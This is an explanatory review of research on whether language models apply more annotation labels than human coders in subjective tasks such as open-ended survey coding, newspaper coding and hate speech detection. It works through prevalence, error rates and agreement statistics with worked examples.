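# Do Language Models Over-Assign Labels? How Their Annotations Differ from Human Ones in Subjective Tasks

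## What does it mean to say that a language model over-assigns labels?

Annotation means labeling texts according to written instructions. A political scientist might want to know how often members of parliament describe migrants as a threat, a psychologist might count expressions of guilt in diaries, and a social media company might look for hate speech. Each needs an annotator, or coder, to go through the texts and decide whether a label applies to each one. The annotator follows a codebook, which contains the written definitions of the labels and the rules for when they apply. Researchers then count the labels, compare them across groups or years, and use them to train and test software.

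Annotators used to be people, either trained research assistants or crowd workers who do small online tasks for small fees. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now apply a codebook to a text and return a label in seconds. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5, a model since replaced, matched trained annotators' labels about 25 percentage points more often than crowd workers did, at about a thirtieth of the price.

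Speed and cost remain the usual reasons for switching to language models, but privacy can be a reason too. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, *How People Use ChatGPT* had models sort about 1.1 million conversations, and nobody on the research team read the users' messages. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight flagship social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. Only 27 used a language model as a measuring instrument, but most of those used the model's labels in their main analysis. Across the 27 papers, models performed 50 separate tasks, 47 of which were annotation.

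AI developers also annotate content, often to keep harmful material out of their products. Older safety filters learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled by hand. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a written policy and a piece of content and determines whether the policy covers it, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning.

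### Why careful readers disagree

For *Not in My Backyard* (2025), Karr, Herbst and colleagues collected posts, news and council debates about homelessness in ten US cities. One post on X reads "They've got all that affordable housing, but the downside is it's in", followed by the name of a city. The writer may resent the housing being there, or may be joking that the city is a bad place to live. One of the available labels was "not in my backyard", which the codebook reserves for opposition to local homelessness developments. The human annotators recorded only a factual claim and an expression of opinion. Of the six language models tested, all since replaced by newer ones, four (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the small LLaMA 3.2 3B) added "not in my backyard", while Phi-4 Mini and Qwen 2.5 7B did not.

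An annotation task is subjective when careful people can reasonably give different answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) attributes such differences to readers supplying part of a text's meaning, so two attentive coders can disagree without either making a mistake. For example, in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, three to five people labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that all of a comment's annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and that no two shared a label for 6.3%.

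A codebook with little detail leaves even more for the annotator to interpret. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and did not define it. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive and left the model to decide what "offensive" meant.

### Where the human answer comes from

To decide whether a model labels too much, researchers compare its labels with human ones, called reference labels. When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for turning several answers into one. The most common rule, according to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), is the majority vote. Another is consensus. For *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), two researchers independently coded 5,072 German answers to a question about why people take part in surveys, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. A study can also exclude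 the disputed texts. Gilardi and colleagues computed accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed, which removes many of the cases a model is most likely to get wrong. Finally, a researcher can count a label as present if any annotator marked it. That makes sense when missing a case has serious consequences, or when minority readings should be preserved.

The choice matters a great deal for rare labels. Karr and colleagues had three annotators label 1,698 texts and published the vote counts. Their task is multi-label, with up to sixteen labels per text, so the mean number of labels per text is a simple overall measure alongside the frequency of each label. The vote counts give the following figures.

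| Rule for the reference label | Texts labelled "not in my backyard" | Share of all texts | Mean labels per text, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators | 4 | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| At least two of three (majority) | 42 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| At least one of three | 177 | 10.4% | 4.7 |
| Average single annotator, for comparison | 74 | 4.4% | 2.9 |

Both rows use the same human annotations, yet "not in my backyard" is about four times as common under the any-annotator rule as under the majority rule. Over-assignment means applying a label to more texts, or more labels per text, than the reference labels do, so the choice of rule can change whether models over-assign or under-assign a label. On the Reddit texts, Karr and colleagues counted a model label as present when at least half of the six models gave it. The share of texts labeled "not in my backyard" was 10.9 percentage points higher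 in these model labels than in the human majority labels, but 5.3 points lower than in the any-annotator labels.

In the last row of the table, an average human annotator used the label on about 74 texts, against 42 in the majority reference. By that standard, the human annotators over-assigned it too, by more than three quarters. A majority vote removes labels that only one person assigned, and those make up most of the assignments of a rare label. The effect is reversed for a common label. The average annotator found a factual claim in about 1,359 texts, while the majority reference has 1,415. So when a study compares one model with a majority vote, some of the gap would also appear if it compared one human annotator with that vote.

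Whether models over-assign a label also depends on how many of them must agree before it counts. Across all of Karr and colleagues' sources, the pooled models assigned "not in my backyard" more often than the human majority did, by 21.0 points if one model's label was enough and by 5.7 points if half had to agree. If all six had to agree, they assigned it less often than the human majority, by 2.6 points.

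### Counting the errors

Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that carry a given label. Two kinds of error move it. The miss rate is the share of texts with the label in the reference to which the model does not give it. The false alarm rate is the share of texts without the label in the reference to which the model does give it. Misses pull the model's count down and false alarms push it up, and together they fix the result exactly:

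model prevalence = true prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true prevalence) × false alarm rate

"True" here means "according to the reference labels". Whether people should be the standard is a separate question. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. Both papers are about model judges, language models that grade the outputs of AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to any label that is either present or absent.

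In an invented collection of 1,000 texts, people have labelled 100 hateful. A model labels the same texts with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10%. These error rates seem low and balanced.

| | Model applies the label | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People applied the label | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People did not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The model misses 10 of the 100 texts that people labelled and adds the label to 90 of the 900 that they didn't. It therefore labels 180 texts in total and overstates prevalence by 80%. Both error rates are 10%, but false alarms outnumber misses because the unlabelled group is nine times as large.

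Researchers more often report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference, here 90 of 180, or 50%. Recall is the share of the reference's labels that the model also assigns, here 90 of 100, or 90%, which is one minus the miss rate. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the model's label count to the people's, here 1.8. Readers can therefore calculate over-assignment from any paper that reports both, even if the paper doesn't mention it.

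Raw agreement, the share of texts on which the model and people match, can be high even when the model over-assigns a label. In this example it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but an annotator who never applied the label would also score 90%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a case from real data, a set of quality ratings for summaries in which anyone who always answered "5" would be right 89% of the time. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared the labels of four language models on Bengali social media posts and found that the models agreed strongly on the frequent default labels but at close to chance level on some of the rare ones.

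The standard remedy is to correct agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa is based on how often two annotators would match if each applied the label as many times as before but chose the texts at random. In the example, both would apply the label to 1.8% of texts and both would withhold it from 73.8%, so they would agree on 75.6% by chance. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible: (90 − 75.6) ÷ (100 − 75.6), or about 0.59. The annotator who never applies the label gets zero. Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for more than two annotators, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall label frequencies. In the example it is about 0.58.

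Correcting for chance agreement can lower a score sharply. Pairs of Karr and colleagues' human annotators agreed on the label "not in my backyard" for 93.8% of texts, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.15. Desai and colleagues found that social scientists most often compared model and reference labels by percent agreement or a measure of association such as a correlation, without correcting for chance.

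Kappa is symmetrical, so it stays the same when the two annotators are swapped. If people label 180 texts and the model labels 100, instead of the other way around, kappa is still 0.59, although the model now under-assigns. No agreement score can show which side applied the label more often, so a reader who wants to know has to look for the two prevalences or the error rates behind them.

Whether a model over-assigns a label depends on the label's true prevalence as well as the model's error rates. With a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 10% each, a model applies the label to 12% of items when the true prevalence is 2.5%, nearly five times the true share. At a prevalence of 50%, the errors cancel and the total is exactly right. At 80%, the model labels only 74% of items. The total is correct when prevalence equals the false alarm rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. Lee and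 colleagues describe a model judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is higher. The same model, with the same error rates, can therefore over-assign a label on a general sample of posts and under-assign it on a sample already filtered for abuse. False alarms distort counts most for rare labels, which include many of the ones people care most about.

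### More labels, wrong labels, more uniform labels

Writers who say that models "over-label" may mean that the models apply a label more often than people do, that the models' labels are wrong, or that those labels vary less than people's. Writers often treat these claims as interchangeable, but the evidence for each is different.

We can tell whether a model labels more than people do by comparing two prevalences, or two means of labels per text, without deciding who is right. This comparison is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose that in the 1,000-text example the model had missed 50 of the 100 texts that people labeled hateful and labeled 50 others hateful instead. Its total would match theirs, but half of its hateful labels would be on texts that people had not labeled hateful. These errors might be tolerable in a study that uses only the total, but not in one that has to identify which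 posts are hateful or who wrote them. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that annotation errors can bias later statistical analysis even when accuracy looks high.

Extra labels can only be called wrong relative to a standard, and on subjective tasks people can disagree about the standard. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) showed people in the United States and the Netherlands short political statements and asked what position the speaker took. One American item attributed to the Republicans the statement that "many immigrants are crossing our borders". Under a strict definition, this sentence contains no position because it proposes nothing. Respondents tended to infer one when they saw the party's name, and tended not to when an X replaced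 the name. That inference is a false alarm under a strict codebook, but it can count as good comprehension under a lenient one that lets annotators use what they know about the speaker. If a model makes the same inference, its false alarm rate depends on which codebook the reference annotators followed. Nakamura and colleagues point out more generally that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both answers.

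Measuring how uniform a model's labels are requires repeated labels, which can come from running the same model again, rewording the question, or using several models. The variation among these labels is then compared with the variation among several people. Gilardi and colleagues found that two runs of GPT-3.5 gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting for randomness and 97% at a lower one, while two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time. The correlation between this kind of agreement and accuracy was positive but modest, at 0.36. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), taking a majority vote over ten differently worded prompts raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement across prompts from 0.71 to 0.95 on one set of tasks. The paper cautions that voting can also entrench a mistake, which it calls "stubborn consistency".

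We can think of each annotator as having a threshold, the amount of evidence needed to assign a label. A model with a low threshold assigns many labels, but it assigns them uniformly only if the threshold is also steady. A threshold can also be steady without being low. A program that marked every text as hateful would be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't rule out over-assignment.

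## Do models assign more labels than people when a text can carry several?

When a survey asks people why they moved house, one answer can mention a new job, a divorce and the rent. A coder with a list of six possible reasons makes six yes-or-no decisions about that answer, and in each one may add a label that another coder would leave out. In most studies that count the labels in such tasks, models assign between a quarter and two thirds more labels than people do. The extra labels are mainly in categories that need interpretation.

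### Open-ended survey answers

The largest comparison, *High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria, 2026), tested eight models against a human consensus on 3,200 answers from the UC Berkeley Social Networks Study, a survey about people's personal relationships. It covers over 19,000 coding decisions, or about six per answer. Soria's software paper, *CatLLM* (2026), describes running eight high-end models, including GPT-5 and Mistral Medium, on 3,208 survey answers. These are probably the same models and answers.

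The models matched the consensus on 82 to 97% of category-by-category decisions, but they assigned 67% more categories per answer than the consensus did. Both can be true because most of the six categories are easy to rule out for any given answer. If the consensus gives every answer exactly one category, and a model gives the same one plus an extra one in two answers out of three, the model assigns 67% more labels and still matches the consensus on 89% of decisions. The web page for Soria's software, CatLLM, advertises 98% accuracy against human consensus for leading models. In this example, a model with that accuracy could still assign 12% more labels than the consensus.

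Small error rates also add up within an answer. The best model reproduced the full set of human labels for fewer than 60% of answers. If errors were independent, a model that made 92% of single decisions correctly would get all six right for about 61% of answers, and a model at 90% would get all six right for 53%. This matters little for counting how many respondents mentioned work, but it matters a good deal for studying which reasons occur together.

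The excess is not a quirk of a few models. Soria (2026), in *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding*, tested 21 models from six providers on four survey questions, and every one of them over-assigned. Precision was 40 to 50 percentage points lower than recall. A gap of 40 points puts the ratio of recall to precision, and so of model labels to human ones, at 1.67 or more. With recall at 90% and precision at 45%, the ratio is 2. (The calculation is exact for labels pooled across categories and approximate for averages over categories.)

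Models add far more of these extra labels in some categories than in others. In *Model Diversity Over Model Size*, Soria (2026) found a false alarm rate of 50% on the most ambiguous categories. If such a category fits 10% of answers, a model with that rate that missed none of them would apply it to 55% of all answers. Counting a label only when several models agreed on it cut the rate to 3%, but this didn't help with categories that had clear criteria, presumably because there were few extra labels to remove.

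One of the software's sample categories for reasons to move covers "a job or school or career change, including transferred and retired". A respondent who moved on retiring clearly fits. One who wanted a shorter commute might or might not, and a model that applies the category in such cases will assign more labels. Soria's earlier *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models*, from 2025, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Mistral Large and a variant of Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. The models struggled with answers that gave several reasons, told a story or left the meaning implicit.

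Part of Soria's 67% excess may come from the reference labels. But in the homelessness texts, a single annotator assigned only about 10% more labels than the majority vote kept, and a difference of that size would explain only a small part of the excess.

Humans and models agree more on which categories are most common than on how often each one applies. When Soria ranked the categories from most to least common, the human and model rankings had a correlation of 0.75 (Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated). Inflation that affects all categories alike wouldn't lower this correlation, since doubling every count leaves the order unchanged. The correlation was below 1 because some categories changed places, as one would expect if the extra labels went mostly to the interpretive ones. Humans and models aligned especially closely on concrete questions,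 such as why people moved or how they tried to make friends.

Results by demographic group are more worrying. The best models agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time on the direction of demographic patterns, such as which group mentions a reason more often. Models also matched the consensus less often for some groups of respondents than for others. Differences in the answers' length, clarity and similarity to the rest of the collection explained some of this gap, but some remained after Soria controlled for them. The 2025 version had found little variation between groups, so the gap may depend on the models tested. If models assign more extra labels to one group's answers than to another's, they can produce a group difference that the human labels don't contain.

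All of these papers come from one researcher and seem to rest largely on the same survey, so they amount to one well-supported result rather than several independent ones. The best evidence that the result holds elsewhere is that *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding* replicated its findings on two public datasets of political and emotional text.

### Newspaper passages about nurses

A smaller study shows which codes models assign more often than people do. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026) built a codebook of ten codes from 317 articles in *De Limburger*. Two researchers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then applied it to 31 of the articles, and all four had to find the relevant passages as well as label them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.703 between the two researchers, compared with 0.487 between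 the lead researcher and GPT-5 and 0.507 between the lead researcher and Gemini.

| Code | Human analysis | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better internal conditions | 11 | 28 | 29 |
| Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| Care takes a toll | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Discrepancy between society and health care workers | 12 | 14 | 25 |
| Issues around vaccination | 7 | 7 | 13 |
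| Disappointment in government | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| External support | 19 | 18 | 21 |
| Unease | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| The great resignation | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Problem-solving | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 138 | 181 | 183 |

GPT-5 applied 31% more codes than the human analysis, and Gemini applied 33% more. Most of the excess comes from the first two rows. Without them, the totals are 111 for the human analysis, 115 for GPT-5 and 127 for Gemini, so the excess falls to 4% and 14%. Both models used "Problem-solving" less often than people did, and Gemini also used "The great resignation" much less often.

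Some of the extra labels were plain mistakes. A hospital spokesperson said that processing the paperwork would be all hands on deck, and both models coded the sentence as nurses being exhausted. Both also assigned "Better internal conditions" to a remark that a hospital was applying a policy, although the context described no improvement.

Although their totals were nearly equal, the models labeled some sentences differently. In the first article, GPT-5 labeled a sentence about calling retired staff back to work "External support", while Gemini labeled it "Problem-solving". For a sentence about staff being pulled in from everywhere, GPT-5 chose "The great resignation" and Gemini again chose "Problem-solving".

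Neither the models nor the people often gave a passage more than one code, although the task allowed it. The human analysis has 138 codes on 136 passages, GPT-5's has 181 on 176, and Gemini's has 183 on 178. The models produced more labels because they marked more passages, which may be partly due to how the text was divided. The prompts asked the models to code sentences, whereas a person could mark several neighboring sentences as one passage. Three sentences about tired nurses would then count once for the person and up to three times for the model. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the gap and some of the low alphas. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because splitting passages should raise the counts of most codes, yet the models used "External support" about as often as the human analysis did and "Better internal conditions" more than twice as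 often.

The study has other limits. It covers only 31 articles from one newspaper, so the counts are small, and a difference of five or six uses of a code could easily be due to chance. The paper reports only one human total, so we can't tell how much two people's totals would have differed. The researchers used the public chat websites in October and November 2025, without a record of the exact model versions or settings. Each model also rewrote the prompt and the codebook for its own use, so the two models worked from different instructions.

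The researchers asked each model to refine its coding after every article. Partway through, they also told GPT-5 that not every sentence needs a code. They then restarted the articles it had already coded and dropped labels it had given a confidence below 0.80. Gemini received no such reminder. GPT-5's count of 181 therefore reflects these corrections and would probably have been higher without them.

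### Fixed passages and free choice

Differences in how people and models split a text can't inflate the label count if everyone labels the same passages. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) divided a discussion among four medical students about a training tool into 48 speaking turns. GPT-4o, an older model, decided whether each of 49 human-written codes applied to each turn. It agreed with the human coders on 96% of the 2,352 decisions.

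GPT-4o applied 151 codes, 24% more than the 122 that human coders applied. It added a code that people had not applied in 57 decisions and left out one that they had applied in 28. The model's false alarm rate was only 2.6%, compared with a miss rate of 23%, but false alarms still outnumbered misses because people had withheld a code in 2,230 decisions and applied one in only 122.

The extra labels were again mostly abstract and emotional codes, such as "excitement", "confusion" and "synthesizing information". When a student suggested adding check boxes for parts of a patient's record, GPT-4o coded the student as having practiced synthesizing information. It also missed some concrete codes, such as "history taking" in a turn that contained those words. The 24% is a rough figure because it comes from a single conversation and the human coders were students new to this kind of analysis.

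Models can also give fewer labels than people, especially when they choose what to label. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), people and GPT-4o each picked and coded passages from interviews with 20 participants. People gave three or more codes to 12% of their passages, compared with 5% for GPT-4o and 3% for GPT-4o with a knowledge base. People gave a single code to 62% of their passages, compared with 78% for GPT-4o without the knowledge base and 91% with it. Of the 428 passages that people picked, 44% were missed by both versions of GPT-4o. An annotator who picks passages freely can stop after the most obvious code, whereas GPT-4o in the medical education study had to answer yes or no 49 times per turn.

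A model that reads too much into texts doesn't always assign more labels than people do. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5 devised its own codes for survey answers, and a human coder then reviewed some of the results. The coder was broadly satisfied but thought GPT-5 over-interpreted short, unclear answers. The coder also pointed to an answer that had several codes in the human coding but only one broad code from GPT-5.

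### Posts about the 2024 US election

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Soria. Six models, all since overtaken by newer ones, decided whether each of five categories applied to each of 97,696 posts from X about the election. Using the same definitions, 34 crowd workers labeled a random sample of 1,000 posts. Three workers labeled each post, and their majority vote served as the reference. Both the models and the crowd often labeled posts as speculation, sensationalism or conspiracy, and rarely as hate speech or satire.

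However, models can rank the categories much as people do and still assign far more labels, as Soria's did, with 67% more. To compare how often models and people used each label, we can estimate a single worker's rate from two published figures, raw agreement and kappa. For speculation, pairs of workers agreed on 67.9% of posts, with an average kappa of 0.21. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 59%, which two people would reach if each applied the label to roughly 28% of posts. The last column below gives the same estimate for the other categories.

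| Category | Share of posts labeled, lowest to highest of six models | Single crowd worker, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 33–59% | 28% |
| Sensationalism | 19–39% | 29% |
| Conspiracy | 17–27% | 18% |
| Hate speech | 4–9% | 7% |
| Satire | 4–8% | 5% |

The estimates are rough because they come from averages over many small groups of workers. In four of the five categories, the estimate for the typical worker falls within the models' range. In the fifth, speculation, all six models labeled more posts than the typical worker. Across all five categories, a worker assigned an estimated total of about 0.9 labels per post. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest count in nearly every category, assigned close to 1.4.

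The gap in speculation labels is wider when the majority vote is the reference. The majority vote of three models identified 85% of the posts that most workers had labeled as speculation, but kappa between the two majorities was only about 0.31. Such high recall with such low kappa implies that the models used the label roughly twice as often as the human majority, or more. The prompt also defined speculation loosely, largely as circulating unverified claims for political advantage, which could describe a great many election posts.

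The election benchmark shows over-assignment in only one broad category. In the other categories, the models assigned labels about as often as individual crowd workers did. These results most likely differ from those of the other studies because the human annotators differed. The crowd workers had only the short definitions that the models had, and they applied them loosely and inconsistently, with kappas ranging from 0.16 for satire to 0.43 for conspiracy. The Dutch researchers had written their codebook together and discussed their disagreements, and they shared an understanding of each code's limits that the codebook did not fully state. In its first attempt, GPT-5 applied a code about support for nurses to the hospitality industry, and after that attempt the researchers had to tighten the definitions and add examples.

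This explanation is untested, because none of these studies had both crowd workers and trained coders label the same texts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was included in both the Dutch study and the election benchmark, and it assigned more labels than any other model in each. Its labeling looked excessive compared with that of two researchers who shared a codebook, but much less so compared with that of crowd workers who read the same few lines of instructions.

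## Do models flag more hate speech and offence than people do?

Language models often label more texts as hateful than people do, sometimes far more, but the difference varies with the model and the prompt, and some models label fewer. Most hate speech tasks ask for a single yes or no per text, so a model can't give one text several extra labels, as it can with survey answers. Each extra label is therefore on a text that people judged harmless.

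### Implicit hate speech in 2024

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three models, all long since replaced, on implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility without slurs or swearing. They took English texts from three datasets, removed those containing profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts. They prompted each model in five formats, ranging from a yes-or-no question to a blank to be filled with "hateful" or "neutral".

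Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 7B usually had much higher recall than precision on two of the three datasets, which means they applied the label more often than people did. On the Latent Hatred dataset, Mixtral applied it 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as people did, depending on the prompt, Llama 0.9 to 1.6 times as often, and GPT-3.5 0.8 to 1.1 times as often. Across all three datasets, GPT-3.5 applied the label less often than people did in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and prompt.

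The prompt format could matter as much as the model. On the SBIC dataset, Mixtral labeled essentially every text as hateful when it had to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No". When the prompt asked for a yes or no and the name of the targeted group, it labeled only 4% more texts as hateful than people did. On the third dataset, ToxiGen, Mixtral instead missed 84% of the hateful texts with the A-or-B format and raised no false alarms. Otherwise, all three models came fairly close to the human count on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's non-hateful texts, which seldom combine minority groups with sensitive topics.

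### Two comparisons with newer models

HateBench is a test for hate speech detectors, made of texts that language models wrote about 34 identity groups. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel the original texts, which people had already labeled. The model labeled 748 texts hateful that people had called non-hateful, and 270 texts non-hateful that people had called hateful. The two groups of texts were of similar size, so the imbalance reflects a difference in error rates. Measured against the human labels, the model's false alarm rate was about 18% and its miss rate about 8%. Overall, GPT-5-mini labeled texts hateful 12% more often than people did.

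The team then checked 900 newly generated texts by hand and found the same tendency, with 58 changes toward "hate" and 19 away from it. In both checks, the model and the people disagreed most about texts from OPT, an early Meta model. Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, and that prompts designed to defeat safety training produced swearing even in texts without hate. Some of the extra "hate" labels may therefore come from a kind of text that people rarely post. The result is more relevant to grading AI outputs for harm than to social media research.

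*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used TikTok comments on videos from six German political parties. Crowd workers labeled 5,000 comments for hostility to immigrants by answering whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, received the same guidelines and questions. GPT-5.2 also did the task with a single question. The error rates in the table were calculated from the published totals and agreement figures.

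| Annotator | Comments labeled anti-immigrant | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 22.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 27% | 15% |

Both models over-assigned the label. Majority voting explains little of the gap, because 3,800 of the 5,000 comments had only one worker's label. The workers also differed among themselves, with the strictest applying the label to 36.9% of the comments they saw and the most lenient to 17.5%. GPT-5.2 with two questions fell inside that range, while GPT-5.2 with one question applied the label at a higher rate than any of the six workers.

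The sample exaggerates the single-question result because Hakimi and colleagues, to collect enough hostile comments, oversampled those that GPT-5.2 had flagged under the single-question prompt. In the full pool of 25,974 comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% with one question and 21.8% with two. The paper compares the second figure with a human rate of 21.7%, but that rate comes from the enriched sample. Reweighting the human labels to match the full pool suggests that people would have flagged about 19% of it. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 over-assigns by roughly a sixth with two questions and by more than half with one.

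The two prompts also defined the label differently. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, whereas the second question in the other prompt asked how a comment portrayed immigrants themselves. Some of the extra labels therefore come from correctly applying a broader definition.

An expert who had not seen the crowd's labels reviewed 120 of the comments. The expert agreed with the crowd on 88% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model applied the label and the expert did not. In many of the notes, the expert described the comment as expressing a restrictive view of immigration policy without contempt for immigrants, or as too vague to be about immigrants.

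False alarm rates are low for some models and target groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the Chinese model GLM flagged 10.4% of non-hateful test statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that Black people use among themselves. MiniMax, another Chinese model, had more trouble with statements that quote hate speech to challenge it, flagging 27 of 173.

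### Unclear results in Bengali

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 older models on 5,000 social media comments in Bengali, also called Bangla. Half of the comments were hateful. The models had to label each comment "not hateful" or choose one of five kinds of harmful content, such as "violence" or "propaganda". The study reports agreement with human labels but no false alarm or miss rates, so we can't tell whether the models flagged more comments as hateful than people did.

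The paper does show that some models' labels were unstable. The researchers told each model to label comments as if it were a person with a given identity, then repeated the task with the identity negated. Changing "journalist" to "not journalist" altered 31% of GPT-3.5's labels, while changing "female" to "not female" altered less than 1% of the labels from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also mixed up overlapping kinds of harm, and removing "offensive" from the list of options improved their scores more than removing any other label.

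*MultiSoc-4D* suggests that models flag less hate speech than people do, the opposite of the German result. On average, its four models missed about 80% of the Bengali posts that people had labeled hateful. The sample contained only 46 such posts, and the miss rate doesn't count posts that only the models flagged. But a model with the average miss rate would have needed about 37 of these false alarms to match the human total, and the paper describes the models as defaulting to "no" when hostility was implied or depended on context. Over-assignment in English or German therefore may not carry over to languages that models handle less well.

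### Opposite errors on the same tweets

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows how far models can diverge on identical texts. Kotte tested Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open models with 7 billion parameters each. These are small models, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The texts were labeled tweets from the TweetEval collection and covered six tasks: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each task had between 280 and 860 tweets. Kotte used four prompts per model, which gave 72 combinations of model, task and prompt.

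Kotte reports both error rates for two of the tasks. The table gives them for the plainest prompt, which contained only the task instructions.

| Task | Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Tweets labeled by model | Tweets labeled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.0% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
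| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | about 31% | about 28% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | about 34% | about 28% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | about 10% | about 28% |

Kotte doesn't state what share of the tweets people had labeled offensive, so the approximate figures are based on a share of 28%, which reproduces the published accuracy scores of all three models.

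On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen flagged more than half of the tweets that people considered harmless. Zephyr flagged the same number of tweets as people did, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 others, so more than a quarter of its labels were wrong.

On offensive language, all three models had a higher miss rate than false alarm rate. Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets and labeled about a third as many tweets offensive as people did. Mistral and Qwen labeled slightly more than people did, because harmless tweets outnumbered offensive ones by more than two to one, so the lower false alarm rate still produced more false alarms than misses. Kotte diagnoses the direction of a model's bias by comparing its two error rates, but when a label is uncommon, this can wrongly suggest that the model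 assigns it less often than people do.

The abortion task offered three labels: "against", "favor" and "none". People had labeled 67.5% of the tweets "against". All three models used that label far less often and used "none" too often. With the plain prompt, Zephyr labeled only 27.9% of the tweets "against".

Kotte then changed the prompt. One version described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm". Another described it as a deterministic labeling function, and a third let it reason briefly before answering.

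| Label (human share) | Model | Plain | Safety | Labeling function | Brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Mistral | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Qwen | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Hate speech (43.0%) | Zephyr | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
| Against abortion (67.5%) | Mistral | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Against abortion (67.5%) | Qwen | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
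| Against abortion (67.5%) | Zephyr | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |

All three models flagged slightly less hate speech when the prompt mentioned safety. No prompt brought Mistral or Qwen within 20 percentage points of the human share of hate speech, and no prompt raised any model's estimate of opposition to abortion above 54%. Changing only the prompt moved Mistral's estimate of opposition by 16.8 points.

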